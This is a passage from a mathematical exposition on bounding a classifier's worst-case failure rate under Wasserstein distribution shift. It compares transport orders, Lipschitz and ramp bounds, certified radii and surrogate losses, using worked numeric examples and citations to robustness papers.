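Whether F includes its boundary can change the worst-case rate at order infinity, though it matters little at order 1 for positive budgets. If a system fails only on numbers above 0, an input at −0.06 is at distance 0.06 from failure, but no move of that length makes it fail, so V_∞(0.06) can be lower than G(0.06). When inputs are finite lists of numbers, including the boundary in F removes this difference, because a nearest failing input then exists. In infinitely many dimensions, there may be no nearest failing input even when F includes its boundary. For example, if the only failing points are one on each axis, with the n-th at distance 1 + 1/n from the origin, then F is closed and its distance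 from the origin is 1, but no failing point lies at distance 1. If P puts all its probability on the origin, G(1) = 1 while V_∞(1) = 0.

Counting inputs at exactly the distance ε can also change the result. For the ten inputs and a budget of 0.2, including the input at 0.2 gives 20%, which is correct because the budget allows moves of exactly 0.2. Excluding it gives 10%. Pydi and Jog show that the choice makes no difference if P has a density on a finite-dimensional space whose metric comes from a norm. The points exactly ε from F then form a porous set, meaning that every small ball contains a smaller ball of fixed relative size that misses the set. Porous sets have zero volume, so P gives them zero probability.

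A measurable selection theorem supplies a single map that sends each input within ε of a failing input to a failing input within that distance. A deterministic rule therefore attains the worst case, and a randomised attack, which draws each altered input from a distribution, can do no better. At order 1, however, the adversary may need to flip a biased coin to decide whether to move an input at the threshold.

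### Higher orders give lower worst-case rates

At the same budget,

V_1(ε) ≥ V_2(ε) ≥ V_∞(ε).

To see why, fix a coupling and let D be the distance it moves an input. The variance of D is E[D²] − (E[D])², which can't be negative, so the average move is at most the root mean square move. The root mean square is in turn at most the largest move. Now take the coupling that is cheapest at order 2. Its average move is at most W_2(P, Q), and W_1(P, Q) is no larger than that, since it is the lowest average over all couplings. The same step from order infinity to order 2 gives

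W_1(P, Q) ≤ W_2(P, Q) ≤ W_∞(P, Q).

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the Wasserstein distance of every order p as the L^p norm of the distance moved. Under a probability distribution, this norm never decreases as p grows. For a given radius, the order-infinity ball therefore lies inside the order-2 ball, which lies inside the order-1 ball, and the same nesting holds for all orders from 1 upwards. A larger ball can't have a smaller supremum of Q(F), so the supremum never decreases as the order falls. Pydi and Jog (2019) and Khim and Loh use this nesting to show that a finite-order adversary is at least as strong as one that alters each input by at most ε.

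*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) calls the finite-order adversary strictly stronger, again citing Staib and Jegelka. Moving all the inputs that are within ε of failure into failure uses at most ε^p × G(ε) of the ε^p budget, which leaves at least ε^p × (1 − G(ε)) for moving inputs that are farther away. The finite-order failure rate is therefore strictly higher unless every input is already within ε of failure or the remaining ones are infinitely far from it.

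As the order p rises, V_p(ε) tends to G(ε). For any r above ε, the formula for V_p gives V_p(ε) ≤ (ε/r)^p + G(r). The first term vanishes as p grows, and r can be arbitrarily close to ε. For the ten inputs at a budget of 0.06, the worst-case failure rate is 0.32 at order 1 and 0.10 + 0.3^p at every order from 2 upwards, which gives 0.19 at order 2, 0.127 at order 3 and about 0.108 at order 4.

### Equal budgets are not equal shifts

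These comparisons hold ε fixed, but ε limits a different quantity at each order. The table gives the budget that the adversary needs to reach various failure rates on the ten inputs.

| Failure rate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| Order 2 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 0.449 | 0.909 | 2.056 |
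| Order infinity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last column lists the mean, root mean square and largest distance to failure. Ignoring inputs of probability zero, the adversary can make every input fail once the budget ε reaches (E[d(X)^p])^(1/p) at finite order p, or the largest distance at order infinity. If distances to failure have no upper limit, no finite budget is enough at order infinity, though one may be at order 1.

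The worst-case rates of 32% at order 1 and 19% at order 2 are for the same ten inputs, so the lower rate doesn't mean the system is safer. To compare orders fairly, one has to start from a single shift and measure its size at each order.

Suppose first that a change of lens moves every input 0.06 units in the same direction. The shift has size 0.06 at every order, and the three bounds on the new failure rate are 32%, 19% and 10%. Order infinity gives the tightest bound because it alone rules out any input moving farther than 0.06 units.

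Now suppose that a fault moves 1% of inputs by 1 unit and leaves the rest alone. The budgets that are sure to cover this shift are 0.01 at order 1, √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. The worst-case failure rates at those budgets are 15%, about 27% and 60%, so the ranking has reversed. All three bounds are loose because a Wasserstein budget doesn't limit how many inputs move. A fault that moves only 1% of inputs can raise the failure rate by at most one percentage point, to 11%.

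Each of these bounds is valid, so a tester who knows the size of a shift at several orders can use the lowest. Combining the limits can't give a lower bound, because moving the nearest inputs first makes a given share of inputs fail with the smallest shift at every order, so the same plan meets all the limits together. For example, if the average move is at most 0.06 and no single move exceeds 0.25, the worst case for the ten inputs is the smaller of V_1(0.06) = 0.32 and G(0.25) = 0.20.

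This shortcut works because every order uses the same distance. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a dual formula for several budgets on different transport costs, with a corollary for worst-case probabilities. The formula is useful when, for example, one budget limits changes in brightness and another limits changes in shape, because the failing picture nearest in brightness may be far away in shape.

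### Matching the order to the threat

Order infinity represents an attacker who can alter every input but must keep each change below some limit, for instance to escape notice. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) use it in *Better Safe Than Sorry* to represent an attacker who slightly alters correctly labelled training examples so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary inputs. They choose the order-infinity ball partly because it matches adversarial risk more closely than other sets of distributions do, and they define distance so that the attacker cannot change labels.

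Tao and colleagues' main theorem relies on the distance being symmetric, so that if the tampered distribution lies within ε of the clean one, the clean one also lies within ε of the tampered one. The error rate on clean data is therefore at most the adversarial risk on tampered data. The same argument applies to a test set that may have been altered. If an attacker moved each test input by at most ε, the failure rate on the original inputs is at most G(ε) computed from the altered ones. They point out that this works only if the defender's ε is at least as large as the attacker's, and that too large an ε makes the bound loose.

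A finite-order Wasserstein bound is valid but pessimistic against a per-input attacker. Khim and Loh show how pessimistic it is for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which penalises inputs that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. The usual Wasserstein bound adds ε times the size of the weight vector to the training loss. Their bound for per-input attacks multiplies that penalty by the share of training inputs that still incur a loss after the worst perturbation. If a good robust classifier reduces that share to a twentieth, the penalty is a twentieth as large.

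Order 1 fits an attacker who has a limited total amount of change to divide among inputs. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 messages, 100 at each of the ten distances from slipping past a filter, and pays a fixed price per unit of change. If the spammer can afford 60 units, the average change is 0.06 per message, so ε = 0.06 and at most 320 messages can get past the filter. Order 2 fits an attacker who has limited energy for injecting interference into a sensor, because a signal's energy grows with the square of its amplitude.

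Effort need not be a power of distance. If the effort of tampering with an input, per unit of probability, is the distance moved plus a fixed 0.1, the adversary still starts with the inputs nearest to failure. Its worst-case failure rate at a budget of 0.06 falls from 32% to 27.5%, because the fixed 0.1 uses up part of the budget.

For a population that drifts without any attacker, order infinity is often unusable. Suppose a worn sensor adds normally distributed noise to a reading, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.06. The noise has no largest value, so W_∞ may be infinite and give no bound, whereas W_2 is at most 0.06 and W_1 at most about 0.048. For the ten inputs, order 2 limits the failure rate to 19% and order 1 to about 29%. The actual failure rate would hardly rise, because the noise would have to exceed three standard deviations to push even the nearest working input into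 failure. The bounds are higher because they allow for the worst case, in which drift affects only the inputs closest to failure, and drift rarely behaves this way.

### When labels can change at a price

Label-preserving transport does not let the adversary change labels, so it excludes labelling mistakes and changes in the correct answer itself, as when users start to regard a kind of message as spam. Both are covered if the transport cost between two labelled inputs is the ordinary distance between them, plus a finite penalty κ if their labels differ.

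If a classifier answers correctly, changing the label makes that answer wrong without moving the input. Any label change adds at least κ to the distance, so the new distance to failure is the smaller of d(x) and κ. The general formula applies unchanged because it depends only on distances.

For the ten inputs at order 1, with the threshold radius at 0.5, the worst-case failure rate stays at 32% if a label change counts as a move of length κ = 0.5 or more. At κ = 0.4, the adversary relabels inputs instead of moving those at distance 0.5, and the rate rises slightly, to 32.5%. At κ = 0.1, every working input is only 0.1 from failure, so the adversary uses its whole budget on labels and the rate reaches 0.10 + 0.06/0.1 = 70%. The same κ gives 46% at order 2. It has no effect at order infinity, where no move can exceed 0.06, but a κ of 0.06 or less would let the adversary relabel every input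 and reach 100%.

At a finite order, the share of inputs whose labels change is at most (ε/κ)^p, where κ is the distance assigned to a label change, so a tester can set κ from a plausible rate of label errors. With ε = 0.06, a tester who wants to allow changes to at most 2% of labels should set κ to 3 at order 1 and about 0.42 at order 2. Both values exceed the threshold radius for the ten inputs, so the adversary gains nothing from changing labels in either case.

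A tester who rules out label changes must still decide whether the classes share a budget. In their 2019 paper, Pydi and Jog give the adversary a separate budget of ε for the inputs of each label, whereas a single ball around P lets it use the whole budget on one label. Suppose the five inputs closest to failure are cats and the other five are dogs. With separate budgets of 0.06 at order 1, the adversary can make about 47% of the cats and 6% of the dogs fail, for an overall rate of about 26%. With a shared budget, it moves only cats and reaches an overall rate of 32%. At order infinity, separate and shared budgets give the same result because the limit applies to each input separately.

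## Lipschitz bounds and why they fail for failure indicators

Researchers often judge a model by its average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. If the loss changes gradually with the input, a transport budget limits how far the average can rise, and nobody has to compute a distance to failure. A failure rate is also an average loss, with 1 for an input that fails and 0 for one that works. But this loss jumps at the edge of the failure region, so the usual bound doesn't apply.

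### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if it never changes by more than L per unit of distance, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L c(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality expresses the order-1 Wasserstein distance through such functions:

W_1(P, Q) = sup { E_Q[f] − E_P[f] : f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 }.

One direction is short. For any coupling (X, X′) of P and Q, f(X′) − f(X) is at most c(X, X′), so the two averages of f differ by at most the average distance moved. The harder direction is that some choice of f comes arbitrarily close to equality. Applied to a loss ℓ with Lipschitz constant L, the short direction gives, for every Q within order-1 distance ε of P,

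E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + Lε.

Inputs A and B are again 2 units apart, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under P and 0.7 and 0.3 under Q. If f is the distance from A, its average is 0.2 under P and 0.6 under Q, and the difference of 0.4 equals W_1. If the loss is 1 at A and 4 at B, then L = 1.5. The expected loss rises by 0.6, from 1.3 to 1.9, which equals L × W_1 = 1.5 × 0.4.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) states the same bound for every Wasserstein order from 1 to infinity. The order-1 bound also holds for higher orders because the order-1 distance never exceeds the higher-order distances.

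The bound can be loose even for a loss with no jumps. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, gives an example of a loss on the number line that rises at rate 1 up to a distance of 1 from zero and at rate 1/2 beyond that. If P puts all its probability on the number 2, the worst-case loss rises by ε/2. The Lipschitz bound allows a rise of ε, because L is the steepest slope of the loss, even when no input lies where the loss is that steep.

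### A jump has no Lipschitz constant

The failure indicator is 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, so it changes by 1 between a working input and a failing one. If the two inputs are a distance δ apart, a Lipschitz constant L must be at least 1/δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

For digital inputs, the Lipschitz constant L is finite but too large to give a useful bound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255 and the metric is the largest change in any pixel, two different images are at least 1/255 apart, so L = 255 is valid. With a budget of 8/255, which Le and colleagues use in their experiments on small images, the upper bound on the increase in the failure rate is 8, or 800 percentage points.

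A second approach to ordinary losses uses the gradient. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) show that for a broad class of losses, the worst case over a small Wasserstein ball is approximately the ordinary expected loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. At order 2, the penalty is ε times the root mean square gradient. Chu points out that this approximation holds only as the budget tends to zero, needs a differentiable loss and isn't an upper bound. The gradient of a failure indicator is zero everywhere except on the boundary of F, where it doesn't exist. If P gives the boundary no probability, the gradient formula therefore predicts no rise in failure probability, whereas the Lipschitz formula puts no limit on the rise.

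### Square-root growth

The true rise depends on how much probability lies close to failure. Suppose that the distances to failure have density g near zero, so that G(r) is about G(0) + gr for small r. At order 1, moving every working input within distance r of failure uses a budget of

∫₀^r g s ds = gr²/2.

Setting this equal to ε gives the threshold radius r* = √(2ε/g). The adversary adds the probability gr* to the failure rate, so

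V_1(ε) ≈ G(0) + √(2gε).

The slope of this curve is √(g/(2ε)), which equals 1/r*, and it goes to infinity as the budget ε goes to zero. For distances spread evenly between 0 and 2, g is 1/2 and the formula for the curve gives √ε, which matches the exact calculation.

At order p, the same inputs use up g r^(p+1)/(p+1) of a total of ε^p. Solving for r and multiplying by g gives

V_p(ε) − G(0) ≈ (p + 1)^(1/(p+1)) × (gε)^(p/(p+1)).

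The exponent is 1/2 at order 1, 2/3 at order 2 and 3/4 at order 3. It stays below 1 at every finite order, so the slope at zero is infinite. At order infinity the rise is gε. The table gives the added failure rate for g = 1/2.

| Budget ε | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.20% | 0.005% |

Reducing the budget by a factor of 100 reduces the added failure probability by a factor of 10 at order 1, about 20 at order 2, and 100 at order infinity.

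The order-1 rise has a finite slope at ε = 0 only if there is a gap, meaning that no working inputs lie within some distance η of failure. The rise is then at most ε/η. Thinning out the inputs near failure without leaving a gap is not enough: if the density of distances falls to zero in proportion to the distance, the rise is proportional to ε^(2/3), which still has infinite slope at zero.

Le and colleagues cite Yang and Gao (2022), alongside Ho-Nguyen and Wright, for characterising worst-case classification error by the transport needed to reach failing inputs. This matters when training against a Wasserstein ball around n sampled inputs. A budget of 1/√n adds at most L/√n to a loss with Lipschitz constant L, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error. With n = 10,000, that budget is 0.01. It adds ten percentage points to a failure rate with g = 1/2, whereas the standard error of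 a measured failure rate is at most half a point. A budget of 1/n would add one point.

### Why a finite sample shows a straight line

A finite sample always has a gap η between the failure set and the nearest working input, so the worst-case failure rate at first grows linearly with the Wasserstein radius, with slope 1/η. This is consistent with the square-root law once we account for the range of radii over which the growth is linear.

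Suppose n equally likely inputs lie at distances 1/(gn), 2/(gn), 3/(gn) and so on, as they would in a perfectly regular sample from a density g. The first line has slope gn and ends at a budget of 1/(gn²), when the adversary has moved the first input. The second line has half that slope, and the third has a third of it. Moving the nearest k inputs uses a budget of k(k + 1)/(2gn²) and adds k/n to the failure rate. For large k, this approximates the square-root formula.

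With n = 10,000 and g = 1/2, the nearest input is 0.0002 from failure and the initial slope is 5,000, but that slope holds only up to a budget of 0.00000002. Moving the nearest 100 inputs to failure takes a budget of 0.000101 and raises the worst-case failure rate by 1 percentage point, compared with 1.005 from the formula. Doubling the sample doubles the initial slope and quarters the range of budgets over which it holds. The slope of a line fitted to the start of the curve therefore depends on the sample size as much as on the system.

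### Smoothing the jump with a ramp

A bound based on Lipschitz constants can still reach the exact answer if a gentler function takes the place of the indicator. The ramp function from the dual, with width r, does this:

max(0, 1 − d(x)/r).

It never lies below the failure indicator, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r because d has Lipschitz constant at most 1. For any failing input z, the triangle inequality gives d(x) ≤ c(x, z) ≤ c(x, x′) + c(x′, z), and taking the infimum over z gives d(x) ≤ c(x, x′) + d(x′). Swapping x and x′ gives the other direction.

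For any Q within order-1 distance ε of P, it follows that

Q(F) ≤ E_Q[ramp] ≤ E_P[ramp] + ε/r.

The first step holds because the ramp lies above the indicator, and the second is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound.

With λ = 1/r, the right-hand side is the expression in the exact dual, so minimising over r gives V_1(ε). Replacing the indicator with a ramp therefore gives an exact bound if the width r is chosen to suit the budget ε. A narrower ramp is steeper, which increases ε/r, while a wider one counts more working inputs as partly failing. With density g near failure, those inputs add gr/2 to the average. The sum gr/2 + ε/r is smallest at r = √(2ε/g), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2gε).

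No other smoothing can improve on the ramp. Let f be any nonnegative function that is at least 1 on F and has Lipschitz constant 1/r. For any input x and failing input z, f(x) ≥ f(z) − c(x, z)/r ≥ 1 − c(x, z)/r. Since f is nonnegative, taking the nearest z shows that f is at least as large as the ramp everywhere.

This proof, unlike that of the general dual, uses the triangle inequality, which squared distance violates. The ramp still gives a valid bound at order 2 because the order-2 ball lies inside the order-1 ball. For the ten inputs, however, that bound is 32%, while the exact value is 19%.

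### Scores in place of distances

For a neural network, computing d(x) is hard, but the network's scores give a lower bound on it. Let the score margin m(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier fails when the margin is zero or negative. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, it falls by at most K per unit of distance, so an input with margin m(x) > 0 is at least m(x)/K away from failure. For example, if K = 10, a picture with a margin of 3 is at least 0.3 away from failure.

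Putting this lower bound in place of the distance can only raise the ramp, so the result is still an upper bound:

Q(F) ≤ ε/r + E_P[ min(1, max(0, 1 − m(X)/(Kr))) ].

Everything on the right except K comes from running the network on ordinary inputs.

The quality of the bound depends on K. Suppose m(x)/K would give the exact distances with the right constant, but an engineer uses a constant that is too large by a factor of a. Every computed distance is then too short by the same factor, which has the same effect as multiplying the budget by a. For the ten inputs and a true budget of 0.06, the curve of V_1 gives this table.

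| Overestimate of K | none | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times | 24 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the failure rate | 32% | 42.5% | 50% | 78.5% | 100% |

Under square-root growth, a constant 100 times too large multiplies the added failure rate by only 10, as long as the result is small.

A network's Lipschitz constant is easy to overestimate by a large factor. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for a network with ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a quick upper bound. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 10 and a second number by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has constant 10, so the bound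 is 100. But the network returns positive numbers unchanged, with or without a ReLU between the layers, and its true constant is 1.

Even an exact global constant may be far too large for the inputs that matter, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit near every test picture but by up to 50 per unit among noise patterns that no camera produces, K is 50. Training a network to have a small constant reduces the problem but restricts what the network can learn.

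### Certificates for losses other than failure

Much of the literature avoids the jump by bounding a surrogate loss that changes gradually and that training can reduce. In classification, a common surrogate is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, the correct label has at most half the probability, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. Dividing a bound on worst-case cross-entropy by ln 2 gives a bound on the worst-case failure rate. For example, if the average cross-entropy is at most 0.10 for every distribution in the ball, the failure rate is at most about 14%. A cross-entropy bound of ln 2 or more implies nothing about the failure rate.

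Sinha and colleagues certify losses that are smooth, meaning that their gradients also change gradually. For a penalty γ, they define the loss at an input z₀ after the most harmful change as

φ(z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀) },

and bound the worst-case loss by γρ + E[φ], where ρ is the budget measured in the transport cost c. This is the dual for a general loss, with γ as the price. The difficulty is to find the supremum, since a search that stops at a poor z gives too low a value and the bound may then be false. If γ is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient and c is strongly convex, as squared distance is, the expression in braces is concave in z. Climbing its gradient then leads to the true maximum. Networks with ReLU units lack this smoothness, and the same search becomes NP-hard.

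A large penalty corresponds to a small budget, so the method is reliable only for small shifts. The guarantee holds for every budget ρ but is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the changes the search finds. In an experiment on two-dimensional data, Sinha and colleagues found that the certificate almost equalled the worst-case test loss near that budget. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the concavity condition held for 98% of the training images, so the search had no guarantee for the other 2%. Their plots also omit the sampling-error term, which they concede may make the full bound too large for security-critical use. A version computed on a test set needs no such term but covers only shifts of that set.

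Weber and colleagues' comparison of earlier certificates shows that every Wasserstein certificate it includes requires Lipschitz continuity or smoothness, and it lists none with a dataset larger than MNIST. Their own method needs only a loss with an upper limit, so it covers failure indicators, and it scales to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. It does this by measuring shift with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the square roots of two probability densities. For a failure rate of 10% and a Hellinger radius of 0.1, their formula gives a worst case of about 20%, regardless of how close the other inputs are to failure.

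The ramp bounds the worst-case failure probability over a Wasserstein ball for any network, given lower bounds on the distances from inputs to failure. The smoothness requirement comes from bounding a loss through its slope or curvature.

Chu drops that requirement for losses in general. The bound uses the largest rise in loss, for each distance t, that can result from moving any one sampled input by at most t. The lowest concave curve on or above these values, as a function of t, gives the certificate. At order 1, the height of the curve at t = ε bounds the rise in expected loss. For the loss with slopes 1 and 1/2, on which the Lipschitz bound failed, the curve at the input 2 is t/2, and the certificate is exact. The method also covers a loss equal to the square root of a prediction error, which is infinitely steep at zero. If the only sampled input has no error and the error grows by 1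 per unit of distance, the certificate is √ε, and the adversary reaches it by moving all the probability by ε.

The theorem also holds for failure indicators, but its certificate treats every working input as if it were as close to failure as the nearest one. The largest possible rise over the sample jumps from 0 to 1 at that nearest input's distance to failure, η, and the lowest concave curve above the jump is t/η up to a height of 1. For the ten inputs, the certificate is 0.10 + 0.06/0.2 = 40%, while the true rate is 32% and Chu's matching lower bound is 18.6%. On the regular sample of 10,000 inputs, where η is 0.0002, a budget of 0.01 gives a certificate of 100%, although the true worst case is 10%. For deep networks, Chu replaces the largest rise over the sample with the largest rise over all possible inputs, which can be built up layer by layer. Some possible input always lies next to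 the boundary of F, so for a failure indicator this version gives 100% at every budget.

The early version of Le and colleagues' paper bounds how much the cross-entropy of a ReLU network can rise under distribution shift. The network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and the upper bound is ε times a constant computed from the steepest region. The lower bound uses only regions that extend infinitely in some direction along which the loss keeps growing. The two bounds are equal if the steepest region extends infinitely in its steepest direction. An adversary can move probability ε/R a very large distance R along such a direction. This raises cross-entropy by about as much as the bound allows, but adds at most ε/R to the failure rate. The worst distribution for cross-entropy may therefore barely increase the failure rate.

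### Ranking models by the wrong loss

The version of the paper current in October 2026 examines when a surrogate loss at least ranks classifiers correctly. Theorem 1 shows that, under label-preserving transport, ranking by worst-case loss agrees with ranking by worst-case error for all finite samples, positive budgets and classifiers only if the loss is a positive multiple of the failure indicator plus a constant for each label. The constants don't affect the ranking because the shift cannot change how common each label is.

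A classifier can have a lower cross-entropy than another and still make more errors. For example, one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of inputs, and on the rest gives it 0.4 and a wrong label 0.6. Its error rate is 10% and its average cross-entropy is about 0.10. Another classifier gives the correct label 0.55 on every input, so it makes no errors, but its average cross-entropy is about 0.60. Le and colleagues extend such examples to shifted distributions at order infinity by placing the inputs far apart and keeping each classifier's scores constant within 1.5ε of every input, so no permitted move changes the scores. At a finite order p, at most (ε/R)^p of the probability can move farther than R, so wide enough regions of constant scores have nearly the same effect.

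Theorem 2 applies when some correct answers have a lower loss than any wrong answer, but others have a loss as high as that of the mildest wrong answers, or arbitrarily close to it. For every budget and order, there is then a sample on which the worst-case surrogate loss favours a classifier with a worst-case error as close to 100% as one likes over one with a worst-case error of zero.

With ten classes, the cross-entropy of a correct answer can be anywhere from 0 to ln 10, about 2.30, while that of a wrong answer can be as low as ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose every test picture shows a cat, and two classifiers each give the same output for every picture. The first assigns probability 0.49 to "cat" and 0.51 to "dog", so it is always wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. The second assigns 0.11 to "cat" and about 0.099 to each of the other nine labels, so it is always right, with a cross-entropy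 of 2.21. Because the outputs don't depend on the picture, these are also the worst-case values at every budget.

These classifiers are artificial, and the theorems prove that reversals exist without showing how often they occur. Le and colleagues also compared one trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. On the ordinary test set, one of the eight had both higher worst-case accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference network at orders 1, 2 and infinity. They also produced complete reversals by putting all of P's probability on a single image chosen for the purpose. In these reversals, the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error of 100% and the other had an error of 0%. Both experiments estimated the worst cases with an attack that searches a limited set of altered images, so the exact worst cases could rank the networks differently.

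Cross-entropy shares this defect with the hinge loss and most other losses that depend only on the score margin, including the ramp in the score margin with K and r fixed. The worst-case average of that ramp is a valid upper bound on each network's error, but it can still rank two networks incorrectly. The ramp in the true distance to failure depends on the classifier's answers all around an input as well as its scores there. When minimised over r, its bound equals the worst-case error at order 1, so it ranks classifiers correctly.

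## Turning certified radii into a guarantee against distribution shift

The exact worst-case failure rate depends on every input's distance to failure, which can rarely be computed for a large network. However, a verifier can often prove that no failing input lies within a certain radius of a given input. This certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to failure, and such lower bounds are enough for a guarantee against distribution shift.

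### Replacing distances with certified radii

Let b(x) be the certified radius of input x, with b(x) = 0 if the verifier proves nothing about it, so that b(x) ≤ d(x) for every input. In the formula for V_p(ε), the distance appears only in the term max(0, 1 − (d(X)/r)^p), and this term can only grow when the distance shrinks. For every r > 0, therefore,

V_p(ε) ≤ (ε/r)^p + E[ max(0, 1 − (b(X)/r)^p) ].

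With the best r, the right-hand side is the rate that the adversary would reach if the certified radii were the true distances. The knapsack argument leads to the same conclusion, because with shorter distances every move uses less of the adversary's budget, so any plan that was within the budget before still is. The radii can fall short of the true distances by different factors, and they can come from different methods.

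Some certified radii affect the bound more than others. In the ten-input example, the order-1 worst case at a budget of 0.06 is 32%. The bound stays at 32% even if the verifier certifies the six farthest inputs only up to 0.5, because 0.5 is the threshold radius.

The bound rises more when the verifier proves nothing about an input. If the verifier runs out of time on the input at distance 0.2, that input counts as a failure and the bound rises to 36%. A time-out on the input at distance 5 raises it to 42%. The adversary would have moved the first input anyway, so losing its certificate only frees some budget, whereas losing the second input's certificate adds a failure that was beyond the adversary's budget.

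The radii and the budget must use the same metric. For a colour image of 3,072 numbers, a radius of 0.03 for the largest change to any one number is also a valid Euclidean radius, because the Euclidean length of a change is never smaller than its largest entry. But a Euclidean radius of 0.03 guarantees a radius of only about 0.0005 for the largest change to any one number.

### Certifying the correct answer

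Many certificates for classifiers prove only that the answer stays the same within the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so it has a certificate everywhere despite its low accuracy. An altered input that a classifier already misclassifies can also have a certificate.

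Using these radii unchanged can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the one failing input among the ten keeps its wrong answer within a distance of 1. A tester who enters 1 as its radius computes a worst-case rate of 22%, but the true worst-case rate is 32%. The tester should use the certified radius only for inputs that are answered correctly, and zero for the rest.

The tester needs the true labels to apply this rule. Cullen and colleagues stress that a deployed system lacks them, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. A labelled test set provides the labels needed to bound the overall failure rate under a shifted distribution, but this bound doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

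### A bound from a single radius

Evaluations often report results at one radius only. Say that an input is certified at r if the system handles it correctly and the verifier has proved that no failing input is closer than r. Let U(r) be the share of inputs that are not certified at r. Then

V_p(ε) ≤ U(r) + (ε/r)^p.

To prove this, we take any Q within the budget and a coupling (X, X′) in which c(X, X′)^p averages at most ε^p. We then split the event that X′ fails into cases by the size of c(X, X′).

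- If the move is shorter than r, there is a failing input closer than r to X, so X is not certified at r. This happens with probability at most U(r).
- If the move is r or longer, then c(X, X′)^p is at least r^p. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most ε^p/r^p.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches t with probability at most m/t, since otherwise the cases at or above t would alone raise the average above m. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

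For the ten inputs and a budget of 0.06, with the verifier finding the true distances, the bound takes these values:

| Radius r | U(r) | Bound at order 1 | Bound at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.314 |
| Exact worst case | | 0.32 | 0.19 |

At order 2, the bound is exact at a radius of 0.2, because the only uncertified input already fails and the adversary uses its whole budget to move an input that is exactly 0.2 from failure. At order infinity, no input can move farther than ε, so for any r above ε the second term is zero and the bound is U(r).

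At finite orders, a radius r no larger than the budget gives no guarantee, because the second term is then at least 1. To reduce that term to 1%, r must be 100 times the budget at order 1 and 10 times at order 2.

If the distances to failure have density g near zero and the certificates are exact, the order-1 bound is about G(0) + gr + ε/r. It is smallest at r = √(ε/g), where it adds 2√(gε) to the nominal failure rate. The exact worst case adds √(2gε), so the bound at the best single radius overstates the increase by about 41%. At order 2, it overstates the increase by about 31%.

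### Bounding the first term from training data

In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) prove the order-1 version of this bound. If the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions is at most μ, the failure rate after the shift is at most the adversarial risk at radius R plus μ/R. They split the moves in the same way, following an argument they credit to earlier work. Neither term depends on the particular shift, so the bound holds even if the adversary chooses the shift after seeing the trained model.

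Their main contribution is a bound on the first term that needs no separate test set. It applies to models fitted by convex optimisation, such as support vector regression, which predicts a band of values. They count the training points that determine the fitted model, which are those it only just fits or fails to fit, plus any others that have a failing point within R. They call this count the adversarial complexity and use it to calculate an upper limit on adversarial risk that holds with a chosen confidence. The user can try several values of R after training and keep the best result, though this slightly lowers the confidence.

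One example uses 500 points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. A new point fails if it lies outside the hull. For a budget of 0.001, the best of 30 radii is 0.023, which limits the failure rate to 20.88% with 99.9% confidence.

Campi and colleagues compare this limit with the failure rates under two shifts that use the whole budget. Moving the probability in the disk's outermost ring to the disk's edge gives a failure rate of 7.19%, but this uses part of the budget to move points that were already outside the hull, which adds no failures. Moving only the probability just inside the hull to just outside it gives 11.78%. They say the worst case is hard to identify precisely, but the second shift should be close to it because it nearly follows the nearest-first rule.

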